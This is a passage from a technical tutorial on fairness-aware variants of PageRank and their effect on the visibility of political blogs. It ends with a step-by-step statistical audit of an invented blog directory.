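The residual version treats all five links alike. Each gets an eighth, so the four sites together receive the half that their group is due. The five links use up five eighths, and the remaining three eighths go to members of the first group that the site may not link to at all. In general, if a site has L links to the under-represented group and R to the other, each link carries (1 − φ)/R and the remainder is

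φ − (1 − φ) × L/R

The operator can divide this remainder equally among the group's members, in proportion to their ordinary PageRank, or in whatever way keeps the utility loss low.

The neighbourhood version would give cross-links much more weight in a political network. A liberal blog with 17 links to liberal blogs and one to a conservative blog would pass half its score through that one link, nine times as much as in ordinary PageRank. Even if the blogger linked to the conservative post to ridicule it, that link would pass on more score than any of the other 17. The residual version avoids this, but only by sending score along links that no blogger made.

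### Fair from every starting point

As the political books showed, the overall share can be fair while readers on each side see mostly their own. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard. A reader who always restarts at site i spends at least a fraction γ of the time there simply because of the restarts. They set this part aside and require the rest to be split in the ratio φ, whichever site the reader starts from:

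s(i) = (1 − γ)φ + γ × L(i)

Here L(i) is 1 if site i is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. They prove that a version of PageRank meets this standard if and only if every site passes on its score in the ratio φ.

One direction is easy to show. If every step leads to the left with probability φ, the left's share is (1 − γ)φ from the steps plus γ × L(i) from the restarts.

For the other direction, let g(i) be the probability that a step from site i leads to the left. For any links,

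s(i) = γ × L(i) + (1 − γ) × (average of s over the sites that a step from i can reach)

If the standard holds everywhere, the average in brackets is (1 − γ)φ + γ × g(i). Putting this into the equation and cancelling the common terms leaves φ = (1 − γ)φ + γ × g(i), so g(i) = φ for every site i.

Changing the restarts cannot balance every reader's view, because it leaves the links as they are. To show both camps of book buyers the same mix, an operator has to override the purchase pattern at every book. The neighbourhood version did this with a high utility loss on the book network, and it strongly promoted the few books that connect the two camps. Those are arguably the right books to promote if balance is meant to show each reader both sides, but if it is only meant to give each side a fair share overall, the original ranking was already fine.

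### Reweighting existing links

A ranking operator may not want to invent links or redirect restarts. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (Wang, Zhou and Gionis, 2026) changes only how much score each existing link carries. Its program, FairGD, measures how far each group's share is from its target, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. The adjustment for a link depends on the linking site's score and on how often a reader who starts from the linked site visits each group. This is similar to the measure of a link's political influence in the section on deleting blogs.

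However the weights are chosen, a group with network share r gets between γr and 1 − γ + γr of the PageRank. For a side with 48% of the sites, the limits are 7% and 92%. The existing links usually narrow this range a lot. In the four-site network, only B links to more than one site, so reweighting can move the left's share only between 25% and 33%.

On the political blogs, Wang and colleagues found that FairGD came closest to the target in most of their tests and changed the link weights less than earlier methods. They also tested restricted versions that kept each weight near its original value, and these did almost as well. But the restriction was loose, because a link's share of its site's score could change by 0.1 plus a tenth or a half of its original value. A blog with 18 links gives each about 0.056, so the program could still cut any of them to zero or nearly triple it.

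### Correcting the scores directly

The most direct correction adds the same amount to every score on one side and subtracts the same amount from every score on the other, stopping at zero. It gives the smallest possible utility loss, so Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues compare their own methods against it. In *FairRARI*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) point out that it is crude, because when they used it to raise the left's share in the book network from 47% to 90%, 37 of the 49 right-leaning books ended up with a score of zero.

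A more modest target could have a similar effect on the blogs. If the left started with a 33% share, as one paper reports, raising it to 48% would take about 0.024 percentage points from each of the 636 conservative blogs. A blog with no incoming links gets only about 0.012 points from restarts, plus some from jumps out of blogs with no outgoing links. Many little-known conservative blogs would probably drop to zero.

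FairRARI applies the same correction after every round of PageRank instead of once at the end. The next round passes the corrected scores along the links, which can smooth out the changes. Kariotakis and Konar prove that the process always settles on a single set of scores. These scores meet the target exactly. The method also works for more than two groups, which would allow a separate target for centrist sites, and an operator can set a minimum score for chosen sites. In the book example, no book's score dropped to zero.

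The four-site network shows how differently the methods treat individual sites:

| Version | A (left) | B (left) | C (right) | D (right) | Left's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PageRank | 0.172 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.390 | 29% |
| Three quarters of restarts at B | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.345 | 35% |
| B passes score only to A | 0.215 | 0.116 | 0.299 | 0.370 | 33% |
| One-off correction, φ = 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.224 | 0.214 | 0.286 | 50% |
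| FairRARI, φ = 0.5 | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.206 | 50% |

In this example, the neighbourhood version gives the same scores as FairRARI. C has the most incoming links, but the one-off correction ranks it last, below even B, which has none. FairRARI keeps C in joint first place but drops D, the original leader, to joint last. Both methods give the left exactly half of the PageRank, so an operator can't use the target alone to decide which ranking is better.

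### A fair share of PageRank, an unfair top ten

Readers see the top of a list, and none of these methods controls who appears there. The clearest evidence comes from the computer scientists. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues raised women's PageRank share from 16% to 30% in two ways and listed the top ten authors for each:

| Version | Women's PageRank share | Women in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PageRank | 16% | 0 |
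| Changed restarts | 30% | 1 |
| Neighbourhood version | 30% | 5 |

Women held either one or five of the top ten places, depending on the method, even though their share of PageRank was the same. The method with the smaller utility loss left the top of the ranking almost unchanged, as expected of a method designed to stay close to the original scores.

The two sides can also have equal shares of the total score while one is missing from the top of the ranking. In the earlier network of twenty sites, with six conservative hubs, the one-off correction raises the left's share from 48.6% to 50%. The five highest-scoring liberal sites then score 6.4% each and the four highest-scoring conservative sites 7.6% each, so the top four are still all conservative.

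To see how the balance changes with depth, Kariotakis and Konar calculated the group's share of the PageRank in each top slice of the ranking. FairRARI was generally close to the target at every depth, while earlier methods often overshot or undershot it until far down the list. This is encouraging, but the measure weights sites by score instead of counting the places the group holds, and FairRARI guarantees the target only for the whole network.

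In *Fair Top-k Katz Centrality via Graph Design*, Qin, Wong and Oettershagen (2026) directly adjust a group's share of the top k places. Katz centrality, essentially the α-centrality described earlier, counts all the chains of links that lead to a site, giving longer chains less weight. They keep this formula fixed and look for the smallest number of new links that would bring the group's share close enough to a target. In their small example, adding two links increases the number of top-four places a group holds from one to two.

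Only sites near the cut-off matter for this. A new link from u to v helps site a catch up with site b if the chains from v lead more strongly to a than to b. The score of u affects only the size of the gain. So a good choice is usually a direct link from a prominent site to one just below the cut-off. Finding the smallest set of links that reaches the target is much harder. Qin and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of that size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their own program has no such guarantee but needed far fewer links than simpler methods in their experiments.

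It's hard to see how a search engine could use this for political websites, since it can't make bloggers link to each other. But a campaign could ask friendly bloggers for links, and it could use the same calculation an operator would use to balance a top ten to find which links would tip it.

An operator who wants a fixed top-k share can fill the places in that proportion. For an even split, the operator alternates between the highest-ranked remaining liberal and conservative sites. Each side keeps its own order, and the split is exact at every even k. On the 2004 blogs, an even top ten would replace one conservative blog under PageRank and four liberal blogs under HITS. The number of replaced sites also measures the change to the ranking in a way anyone can understand, unlike a sum of squared differences.

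### What the corrections cost

The papers measure how far each altered ranking is from ordinary PageRank. Kariotakis and Konar use total variation, the fraction of all PageRank that has to move from some sites to others. FairRARI stayed close to the minimum on most of their 22 datasets. The earlier methods typically moved about half of all PageRank, even when the original ranking already met the target. This makes sense for the locally fair methods, which force every site to share fairly whether or not the total needs correcting. But it is surprising for changed restarts, because equal restarts would leave the original ranking as it was. The large shift may therefore partly reflect how the program searches for a solution.

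FairRARI also added at most 10% to the running time of PageRank, so computing power is no obstacle to balancing a ranking.

The changes needed on the political blogs are hard to compare because the papers report different original PageRank shares for the left. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues give 33%, Kariotakis and Konar 25%, and Wang and colleagues 48%, for almost the same set of blogs. Kariotakis and Konar used a copy with 16,717 links instead of about 19,000, which may explain part of the difference. The 48% is close to the 49% that Adamic and Glance's link counts imply. If 48% is right, a target of 48% requires no correction. Reaching that target from 33% would require moving at least 15% of all PageRank, and from 25% at least 23%.

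Wang and colleagues also tested whether their method keeps the order of blogs within each side, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For FairGD on the blogs, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, depending on the target. These low values may overstate how much the order changed. The correlation was only 0.56 at a target of 50%, even though by their figure the left already had 48% and the ranking hardly needed to change. Many blogs have no incoming links and so have exactly equal scores. If a program puts tied blogs in an arbitrary order, the correlation falls without any real change in the ranking. On a network of news articles from Microsoft News, where one group started at 26%, the correlation was at least 0.97 for targets from 20% to 50% and fell to 0.88 at 90%.

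These figures measure how far a ranking moves from ordinary PageRank, not how good the results are for a reader. A small change can push a reliable site off the first page, and even a large one is harmless if the original order was poor. To measure the real loss, someone would have to ask people to judge the old and new lists without telling them which is which, and none of these papers did.

### Arguments over enforcing balance

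Correcting a ranking is easiest to justify when the ranking itself adds to an imbalance. In the earlier example of a side with 42.4% of the links but only 33% of the PageRank, an operator who sets φ to 42.4% removes only the imbalance that PageRank added. The choices of the people who made the links still count in full, and nobody has to decide how much visibility each side deserves. Raising φ to the side's network share of 48% goes further because it also overrides those choices.

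A common objection is that politics is not a protected trait. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues define fairness as the absence of discrimination against a group based on a trait such as gender or race, then treat left-leaning blogs as the protected group. But people choose their political views, and those views, unlike race, can be factually wrong. Blogs also lack a person's claim to equal treatment.

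Rules from employment law also fit badly. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues suggest the US 80% rule as one policy for choosing φ. Under this rule, a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the most successful group's rate. In the 2004 PageRank top ten, four of 758 liberal blogs and six of 732 conservative blogs got a place, so the liberals' rate was 64% of the conservatives' and clearly failed the rule. If one conservative blog's place had gone to a liberal blog, the figure would have been 97%, which passes.

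Supporters of balance can reply that they are protecting readers rather than blogs, because voters may need to see the main arguments on each side, whatever rights the sites have. This reply works, but it means φ should not depend on how many blogs each side has, and there is no obvious reason to stop at two sides. The reply also supports rules about the top places, or about what each reader sees, more than a rule about total PageRank.

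Another worry is that a side could gain by creating more blogs. If φ equals network share and liberals add 200 empty blogs with no links to the 2004 network, their target rises by 5.8 points, from 50.9% to 56.7%. They could also gain under ordinary PageRank, because new blogs attract restarts and can link to blogs on their own side. If the new blogs link as the existing ones do and 9% of each side's links go to the other side, the two-group formula gives liberals a gain of about 2.9 points under ordinary PageRank, half the gain under the target.

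An operator can remove this incentive by fixing φ in advance or basing it on readers. But the political labels then become valuable. In the one-off correction from 33% to 48%, every blog labelled liberal gains about 31% of an average blog's score and every blog labelled conservative loses up to 29%. A site near the middle would have good reason to present itself as liberal, which independent labelling would help prevent.

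Balance can also lower relevance or reliability. If one side has fewer good sites on a topic, a fixed share forces the operator to promote worse ones. A quota for the right might have raised some of the far-right sites with poor trust scores in The Economist's test. The operator could remove unreliable sites first and balance the rest. That protects readers from the worst sites, but the dispute is then about whoever judges reliability. It also fails if too few sites pass the filter. A page of 20 stories with a 30% target for the right needs six right-leaning stories, so if only five right-leaning outlets pass, at least one has to appear twice.

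Wang and colleagues warn that the tools that correct an imbalance can just as easily create one, and that an operator could use them to suppress content. Their program lets the user set any φ, and they tested values from 10% to 90%. They recommend independent audits and clear documentation of an intervention's goals. For a political ranking, the operator should at least publish φ, the labels, the list of sites and the ranking before correction. Outsiders could then count how many places each side gained or lost. They would need the uncorrected ranking to tell a correction from a deliberate bias.

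## A political blog directory: an audit from start to finish

An invented directory of political blogs shows how the steps of an audit fit together. It lists 600 blogs, 330 liberal and 270 conservative, and ranks them by PageRank with γ = 0.15. The top 50 contains 35 liberal blogs. An auditor wants to know whether liberal blogs are over-represented in the top 50, whether any over-representation comes from PageRank or from the links, and how far to trust the answers.

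### Writing down the question first

Before computing a ranking, the auditor writes down the question: does PageRank give liberal blogs a larger share of the top 50 than their share of the directory? This fixes the algorithm, the value of k and the baseline. An auditor who looks at the results first can easily choose whichever combination gives the most striking figure.

The auditor should justify the choice of baseline. The directory lists all its blogs on equal terms, so the liberals' network share (55%) is a natural choice. Someone who thinks popular blogs deserve more visibility would prefer the liberals' share of incoming links (62%). The auditor can report both but should name the main one in advance. It also helps to decide what would count as balanced, such as 25 to 30 liberal blogs in the top 50.

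### Which blogs and which links

Adamic and Glance made many small decisions in collecting the 2004 blogs. They tried to fetch 1,494 front pages and obtained pages of at least 8 kilobytes from 676 liberal and 659 conservative blogs. Some of the others had closed or moved. They ignored blogrolls on secondary pages. For links in posts, they used a system that removed links generated by a blog's template, because some hosting services automatically add links to recently updated blogs.

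If a blog's page fails to download, the blog still receives links but seems to make none. It becomes a dead end, which pulls each side's PageRank share towards that side's share of the network. The auditor should retry failed pages over several days.

For the directory, the rules might be:

- include every listed blog that has published a post in the past 90 days;
- merge different addresses of the same blog and ignore links from a blog to itself;
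- count at most one link from any blog to any other;
- use blogroll links for the main ranking and links in recent posts for a second one.

The 600 blogs are those left after the first two rules. A lead in both networks is more convincing than a lead in only one.

### Labelling the blogs

Two coders read recent posts from each blog and independently label the blog, using a written definition of each side. They should not see the ranking or the blogrolls, so that the links cannot influence the labels.

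In the example, both coders call 310 blogs liberal and 250 conservative, and they disagree about 40. They therefore agree on 93% of the blogs. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since each coder calls 55% of the blogs liberal. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505, so κ is 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A third coder, who does not know the first two coders' labels, assigns 20 of the 40 disputed blogs to each side.

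If the coders' mistakes are independent, disagreement on 6.7% of the blogs implies that each coder is wrong about 3.5% of the time. But the agreement rate doesn't show mistakes that both coders make, such as taking a parody at face value. The auditor should also report agreement for the top 50 separately, because each wrong label there changes the liberals' share by two percentage points.

Software could label the blogs much faster, but its errors need the same scrutiny. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) found that errors in inferred demographic labels can cause "fair" ranking algorithms to produce unfair rankings. They advise developers not to use such labels in these algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. An auditor could use a language model as one coder and a person as the other, then measure their agreement in the same way.

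### The share at every k

The liberals' representation ratio in the top 50 is 70% divided by 55%, or 1.27. The auditor also plots their share for every k from 1 to 600. Some points on the curve are:

| k | Liberals | Share | Representation ratio | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 1.45 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 1.36 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 64 | 64% | 1.16 | 2.0 |
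| 200 | 118 | 59% | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 330 | 55% | 1.00 | – |

The ratio is highest in the top ten, but the evidence there is weaker than in the top 50 because chance can easily make ten places lopsided. The last column comes from a test that randomly reassigns the labels.

### Relabelling the blogs at random

The auditor keeps the network and the ranking fixed, shuffles the 330 liberal and 270 conservative labels among the blogs, and counts the liberal ones in the top 50. Repeating this 10,000 times shows which counts are likely if side and rank are unrelated. *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020) explains that shuffling labels this way preserves the network's structure but breaks any correlation between it and the labels.

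For a single k, a formula gives the same answer. With network share s and N blogs, the expected number of liberals is k × s, and the standard deviation is

√[k × s × (1 − s) × (N − k)/(N − 1)]

For the top 50, the mean number of liberals under random relabelling is 27.5 and the standard deviation is 3.4. In 1.8% of relabellings, the top 50 contains 35 or more liberals, and in 3.7% the count is at least as far from 27.5 as 35 is, in either direction. The auditor should report the two-sided figure, 3.7%.

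A curve with 600 points has many chances to look unusual somewhere, so the auditor can test the curve as a whole. For each relabelling, the auditor records the largest deviation at any k, in standard deviations, and then compares the real ranking's largest deviation with these values.

### Does PageRank add anything to the links?

Random relabelling cannot distinguish the algorithm's effect from that of the links. The auditor therefore repeats the test but shuffles labels only among blogs with similar numbers of incoming links.

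| Incoming links | Blogs | Liberal blogs | Blogs in top 50 | Liberals expected in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 30 | 21 (70%) | 28 | 19.6 |
| 50 to 99 | 50 | 33 (66%) | 18 | 11.9 |
| 20 to 49 | 120 | 66 (55%) | 4 | 2.2 |
| Under 20 | 400 | 210 (52.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 330 | 50 | 33.7 |

The expected number is now 33.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and 34% of these relabellings produce 35 or more liberals. The number of links therefore accounts for most of the liberals' lead. The test could still miss a modest effect of the algorithm, because the result would be significant at the 5% level only with 38 or more liberals, even in a one-sided test for a liberal lead.

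If the bands are too wide, a lead that comes from link counts can look like an effect of PageRank in this test. For example, if liberal blogs in the second band had about 90 links each and conservative ones about 55, a plain count of links would already put the liberal blogs first. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer blogs to swap.

Ranking the blogs by number of incoming links provides a second check. In the example, 47 blogs make the top 50 outright, 33 of them liberal, and six more tie for the last three places. Two of those six are liberal, so breaking the tie at random adds one liberal blog on average, for a total of 34, compared with 35 under PageRank.

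### When like links to like

Randomly shuffling the labels can make a result look more certain than it is. Blogs that share the same hubs tend to rise in the ranking together, but shuffling scatters the liberal labels across these clusters. The shuffled counts therefore vary less than counts from real networks in which each side links mostly to itself.

Lee and Ogburn (2019) measured a similar effect in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*. They simulated two unrelated traits that each spread through the same network, then estimated the association between them. When they shuffled one trait, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.031, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero 94.8% of the time. When both traits strongly followed the network, the standard deviation was 0.074 and the intervals contained zero only 71% of the time.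 The estimates still averaged about zero, so the false associations had no consistent direction.

By a rough calculation, if the directory's top 50 consisted of ten blocks of five blogs, with each block entirely on one side, the standard deviation of the number of liberal blogs would be about 7.6 instead of 3.4. The top 50 would then include at least 35 liberal blogs about a quarter of the time, compared with 1.8% under ordinary relabelling.

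To detect dependence, Lee and Ogburn adapted Moran's I, a statistic from geography:

I = [Σ w(i, j) × (y(i) − ȳ) × (y(j) − ȳ)] / [W × variance of y]

The sum runs over all pairs of blogs. y(i) is the value for blog i, ȳ is the average, w(i, j) is 1 if i links to j and 0 otherwise, and W is the number of links. I is near 0 if linked blogs are no more alike than other pairs. With liberal blogs given the value 1 and conservative blogs 0, I is 0.79 if 57% of links join two liberal blogs, 34% join two conservative blogs and 9% join a liberal blog and a conservative one.

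Political labels will almost always show such dependence, so the auditor should also calculate I for the PageRank scores. If both values are well above zero, the p-value from random relabelling is probably too small. Lee and Ogburn provide an R package that runs this test and another for categories such as political side.

Correcting the problem is harder than detecting it. Dong, Zigler and Lee (2025) tested two corrections in *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables*. Pre-whitening removes the shared dependence from both variables before they are compared, while a network autocorrelation model includes it in a regression. Both reduced false associations when their assumptions about how traits spread were correct, but the results were sensitive to wrong assumptions. An auditor of blogs seldom knows enough to choose between them. It is more practical to simulate networks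 with the observed homophily but no built-in advantage for either side, and count how often one side gets 35 places.

Liberals still hold 35 of the 50 places, but their lead may reflect nothing more than how a few clusters happened to form.

### What labelling errors do

If the coders mislabel 10% of each side, the liberals' apparent share of any list is

apparent share = 0.9 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

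True shares of 75% in the top 50 and 56% in the directory then appear as 70% and 55%. The errors shrink the gap from almost 19 percentage points to 15, and the ratio from 1.33 to 1.27.

Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, give the general correction. If p and q are the error rates for the two sides,

true gap = measured gap / (1 − p − q)

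This holds if, among blogs on the same side, errors are unrelated to rank. They tested such corrections on a dataset of authors ranked by number of fans. A program that guessed gender from first names misclassified 9% of the men and 12% of the women, and the corrected measures were much closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones.

The correction can also shrink the measured gap. Suppose bloggers choose whom to link to from the directory's list of liberals, so that a blog's popularity depends on its label rather than its actual politics. Ghazimatin and colleagues' formula for this case turns the measured gap of 15 points into a true gap of 12. Because the error rates are the same in both cases, the auditor also has to know how the errors arose.

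The auditor cannot correct for labelling errors without assuming something about them. Coders might label every blog in the top half of the ranking liberal and every blog in the bottom half conservative. If they are right, the ranking is as one-sided as it could be. But they may have labelled prominent blogs liberal and obscure ones conservative regardless of their posts, while the two sides are really spread evenly. The auditor would see the same data in both cases. Ghazimatin and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that an auditor with only labels and ranks cannot tell a fair ranking from a maximally unfair one.

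The easiest remedy is to check the top 50 labels again by hand. If those labels are correct and 10% of each side is mislabelled only further down the ranking, the liberals' share of the directory is really 56% and their ratio is 1.25, almost the same as before.

### Resampling the links

A crawl records only some of the links that bloggers might have made. To see how much this affects the ranking, the auditor can create many slightly different networks from the same data, recompute PageRank on each, and count the liberal blogs in the top 50.

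For links from posts, the auditor draws posts at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample has as many posts as the original. Some posts appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor draws whole posts because links in the same post are related. *Resampling effects on significance analysis of network clustering and ranking* (Mirshahvalad, Beauchesne and colleagues, 2012) compared resampling whole articles with treating every citation as independent, using citations between 11,373 scientific journals. Rankings varied about 26% more when whole articles were resampled. *Science* always ranked first when citations were treated as independent, but sometimes fell to second when articles were resampled.

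AI search engines pose a similar problem because one answer can cite several sources. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) therefore resamples whole answers. Its confidence intervals were wide, and many apparent differences in how often websites were cited could have been noise.

Blogrolls are harder to resample because each blog has only one. If the auditor resamples whole blogrolls, about 37% of them drop out each time, and those blogs become dead ends, just as they would if their downloads had failed. Drawing other blogrolls twice doesn't compensate for this, because PageRank still divides each blog's score among its links in the same proportions.

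The audit could instead resample the links within each blogroll. A blog with 18 links gets 18 random draws from its own list, and a link drawn twice passes on twice as much score. *Ranking nodes in growing networks* (2015) counts repeated links this way when it recomputes PageRank on resampled data. The method keeps every blogroll but treats the links within each one as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

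Each blog's position also needs a range. *Computational Structure of Pairwise Housing Connectedness Networks* (2026), which ranks districts of Seoul by PageRank and other measures, gives the median position over 2,000 resamples and the range containing the middle 95%. A blog in 48th place might have a range of 31 to 80, so saying it "made the top 50" without giving the range would be misleading.

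### Changing the settings, the algorithm and the date

Researchers don't agree on the best restart probability. *A singular perturbation approach for choosing PageRank damping factor* argues for γ close to 0.5, and *PureRank* (2025) notes that 0.4 or 0.5 may suit some uses, such as ranking sports teams. An auditor could therefore try 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5.

Bressan and Peserico (2010) proved in *Choose the damping, choose the ranking?* that in some networks of about two million sites, changing γ from 0.150 to 0.149 reverses the order of the whole top 1,000, but they found that ranks were relatively stable in two real networks, the Italian web and a citation archive. *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) found larger movements in a network of 281,903 nodes, where changing γ by 0.1 moved some of the top 50 by up to three times their original rank. Testing four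 values of γ therefore cannot prove that the ranking is stable between them, but a side's share of the top 50 may hardly change even when individual blogs move a lot.

The auditor also compares PageRank with HITS and a ranking by number of incoming links, and deletes each blog in turn, as Xie and colleagues did with the 2004 blogs. In both tests, the auditor counts the liberal blogs in each top 50.

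Finally, the auditor repeats the crawl every month. Resampling cannot replace this step because it reuses the links found on one date. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* reports that an interval from a single sample did not always contain the average over nine daily samples. But most blogroll links stay the same from month to month, so five monthly crawls that agree are much weaker evidence than five independent crawls that agree.

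### Comparing complete lists

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) can measure how much the order of individual blogs changes in these tests. The 2017 audit of Google used it to compare pairs of results pages. Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced RBO in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010) and designed it for lists that are incomplete or contain different items.

Setting the parameter p to 0.98 suits this audit because it gives the first 50 places 85% of the weight. At 0.99, the default in PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, they get only 67%. An auditor who has only the top 50 of each list cannot calculate an exact score. At p = 0.98, two lists with identical top 50s could have an RBO anywhere from 0.85 to 1, depending on the places below.

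Ties are common among blogs with no incoming links. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that breaking ties by an item's ID inflates the overlap score, because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. The paper provides one version of the measure for comparisons with a reference ranking, which averages over all possible orders of the tied items, and another for cases where neither list is the reference. The averaging version is appropriate here because the original PageRank list is the reference.

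RBO does not measure political balance. If the 50th and 51st blogs swap places and belong to different sides, the liberal count in the top 50 changes by one, but RBO falls by only 0.00015. Shuffling the liberal blogs among the places they already hold can greatly reduce RBO without changing either side's share at any k.

### Software

NetworkX, a free Python library, computes PageRank and HITS. Its PageRank setting `alpha` is 1 − γ, so γ = 0.15 means `alpha=0.85`. The Python toolkit rbstar computes RBO, averages over ties, and reports the lowest and highest possible scores for incomplete lists (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025, *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*). If the directory's owner wants to try a corrected ranking, pygrank's *Fairness* page shows how to run fairness-aware versions of PageRank, including a locally fair one. The relabelling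 and resampling tests need only a short loop around these programs.

### A one-page report

The completed report for the directory could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question, fixed in advance | Does PageRank (γ = 0.15) give liberals more of the top 50 than their share of the directory? |
| Blogs | 600 active blogs: 330 liberal, 270 conservative |
| Links | Blogrolls, one link per pair of blogs; crawl date and number of failed pages |
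| Labels | Two coders; 93% agreement, κ = 0.87; third coder settled 40 blogs |
| Main result | 35 liberals in the top 50; ratio 1.27 |
| Ratio to share of incoming links | 1.13 |
| Random relabelling | Expected 27.5, standard deviation 3.4; two-sided probability 3.7%, probably too low because of clustering |
| Relabelling within link bands | Expected 33.7, standard deviation 2.0; probability of 35 or more, 34% |
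| If 10% of each side is mislabelled | True ratio 1.33 if errors are unrelated to rank |
| Resampled blogroll links, middle 95% | 30 to 38 liberals |
| Links from posts | 33 liberals; 28 to 38 with resampled posts |
| γ from 0.05 to 0.5 | 34 to 36 liberals; lowest RBO 0.86 |
| Ranking by incoming links | 34 liberals; RBO 0.81 |
| HITS authority | 46 liberals; RBO 0.38 |
| Deleting each blog in turn | 33 to 36 liberals |
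| Five monthly crawls | 33 to 36 liberals |
| Data and code | Location of the blog list, labels, links and programs |

The auditor should attach the plot of shares at every k and mention any departure from the original plan. The lower end of the range for posts, 28, is almost exactly what proportional representation would give, so the evidence for a liberal lead is weaker in posts than in blogrolls.

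### What each pattern of results permits

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Ratio near 1 and a narrow range under resampling | No sizeable over-representation relative to this baseline |
| Ratio near 1 but a wide range | The audit cannot rule out a lean in either direction |
| Ratio above 1, unusual under random relabelling but not within link bands | The side is over-represented, and the number of incoming links is enough to explain it |
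| Ratio above 1 and unusual in both tests | PageRank probably adds to the lead; check dead ends and which blogs make the links |
| Large lead under HITS only | The lead depends on HITS, probably because of a tightly knit group |
| Lead disappears after deleting one blog or in the next crawl | The lead existed in one crawl but is not a stable feature of the directory |
| Lead depends on a few disputed labels | No conclusion until the auditor has checked those labels |

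The directory fits the third row. The auditor can report that liberals were over-represented in the top 50 relative to their share of the blogs, and that PageRank added no detectable advantage beyond the one they already had in links. The audit does not explain why liberal blogs attracted more links. They may have been better or older, or their authors may have linked to one another more often. Finding out would require evidence about the blogs themselves.
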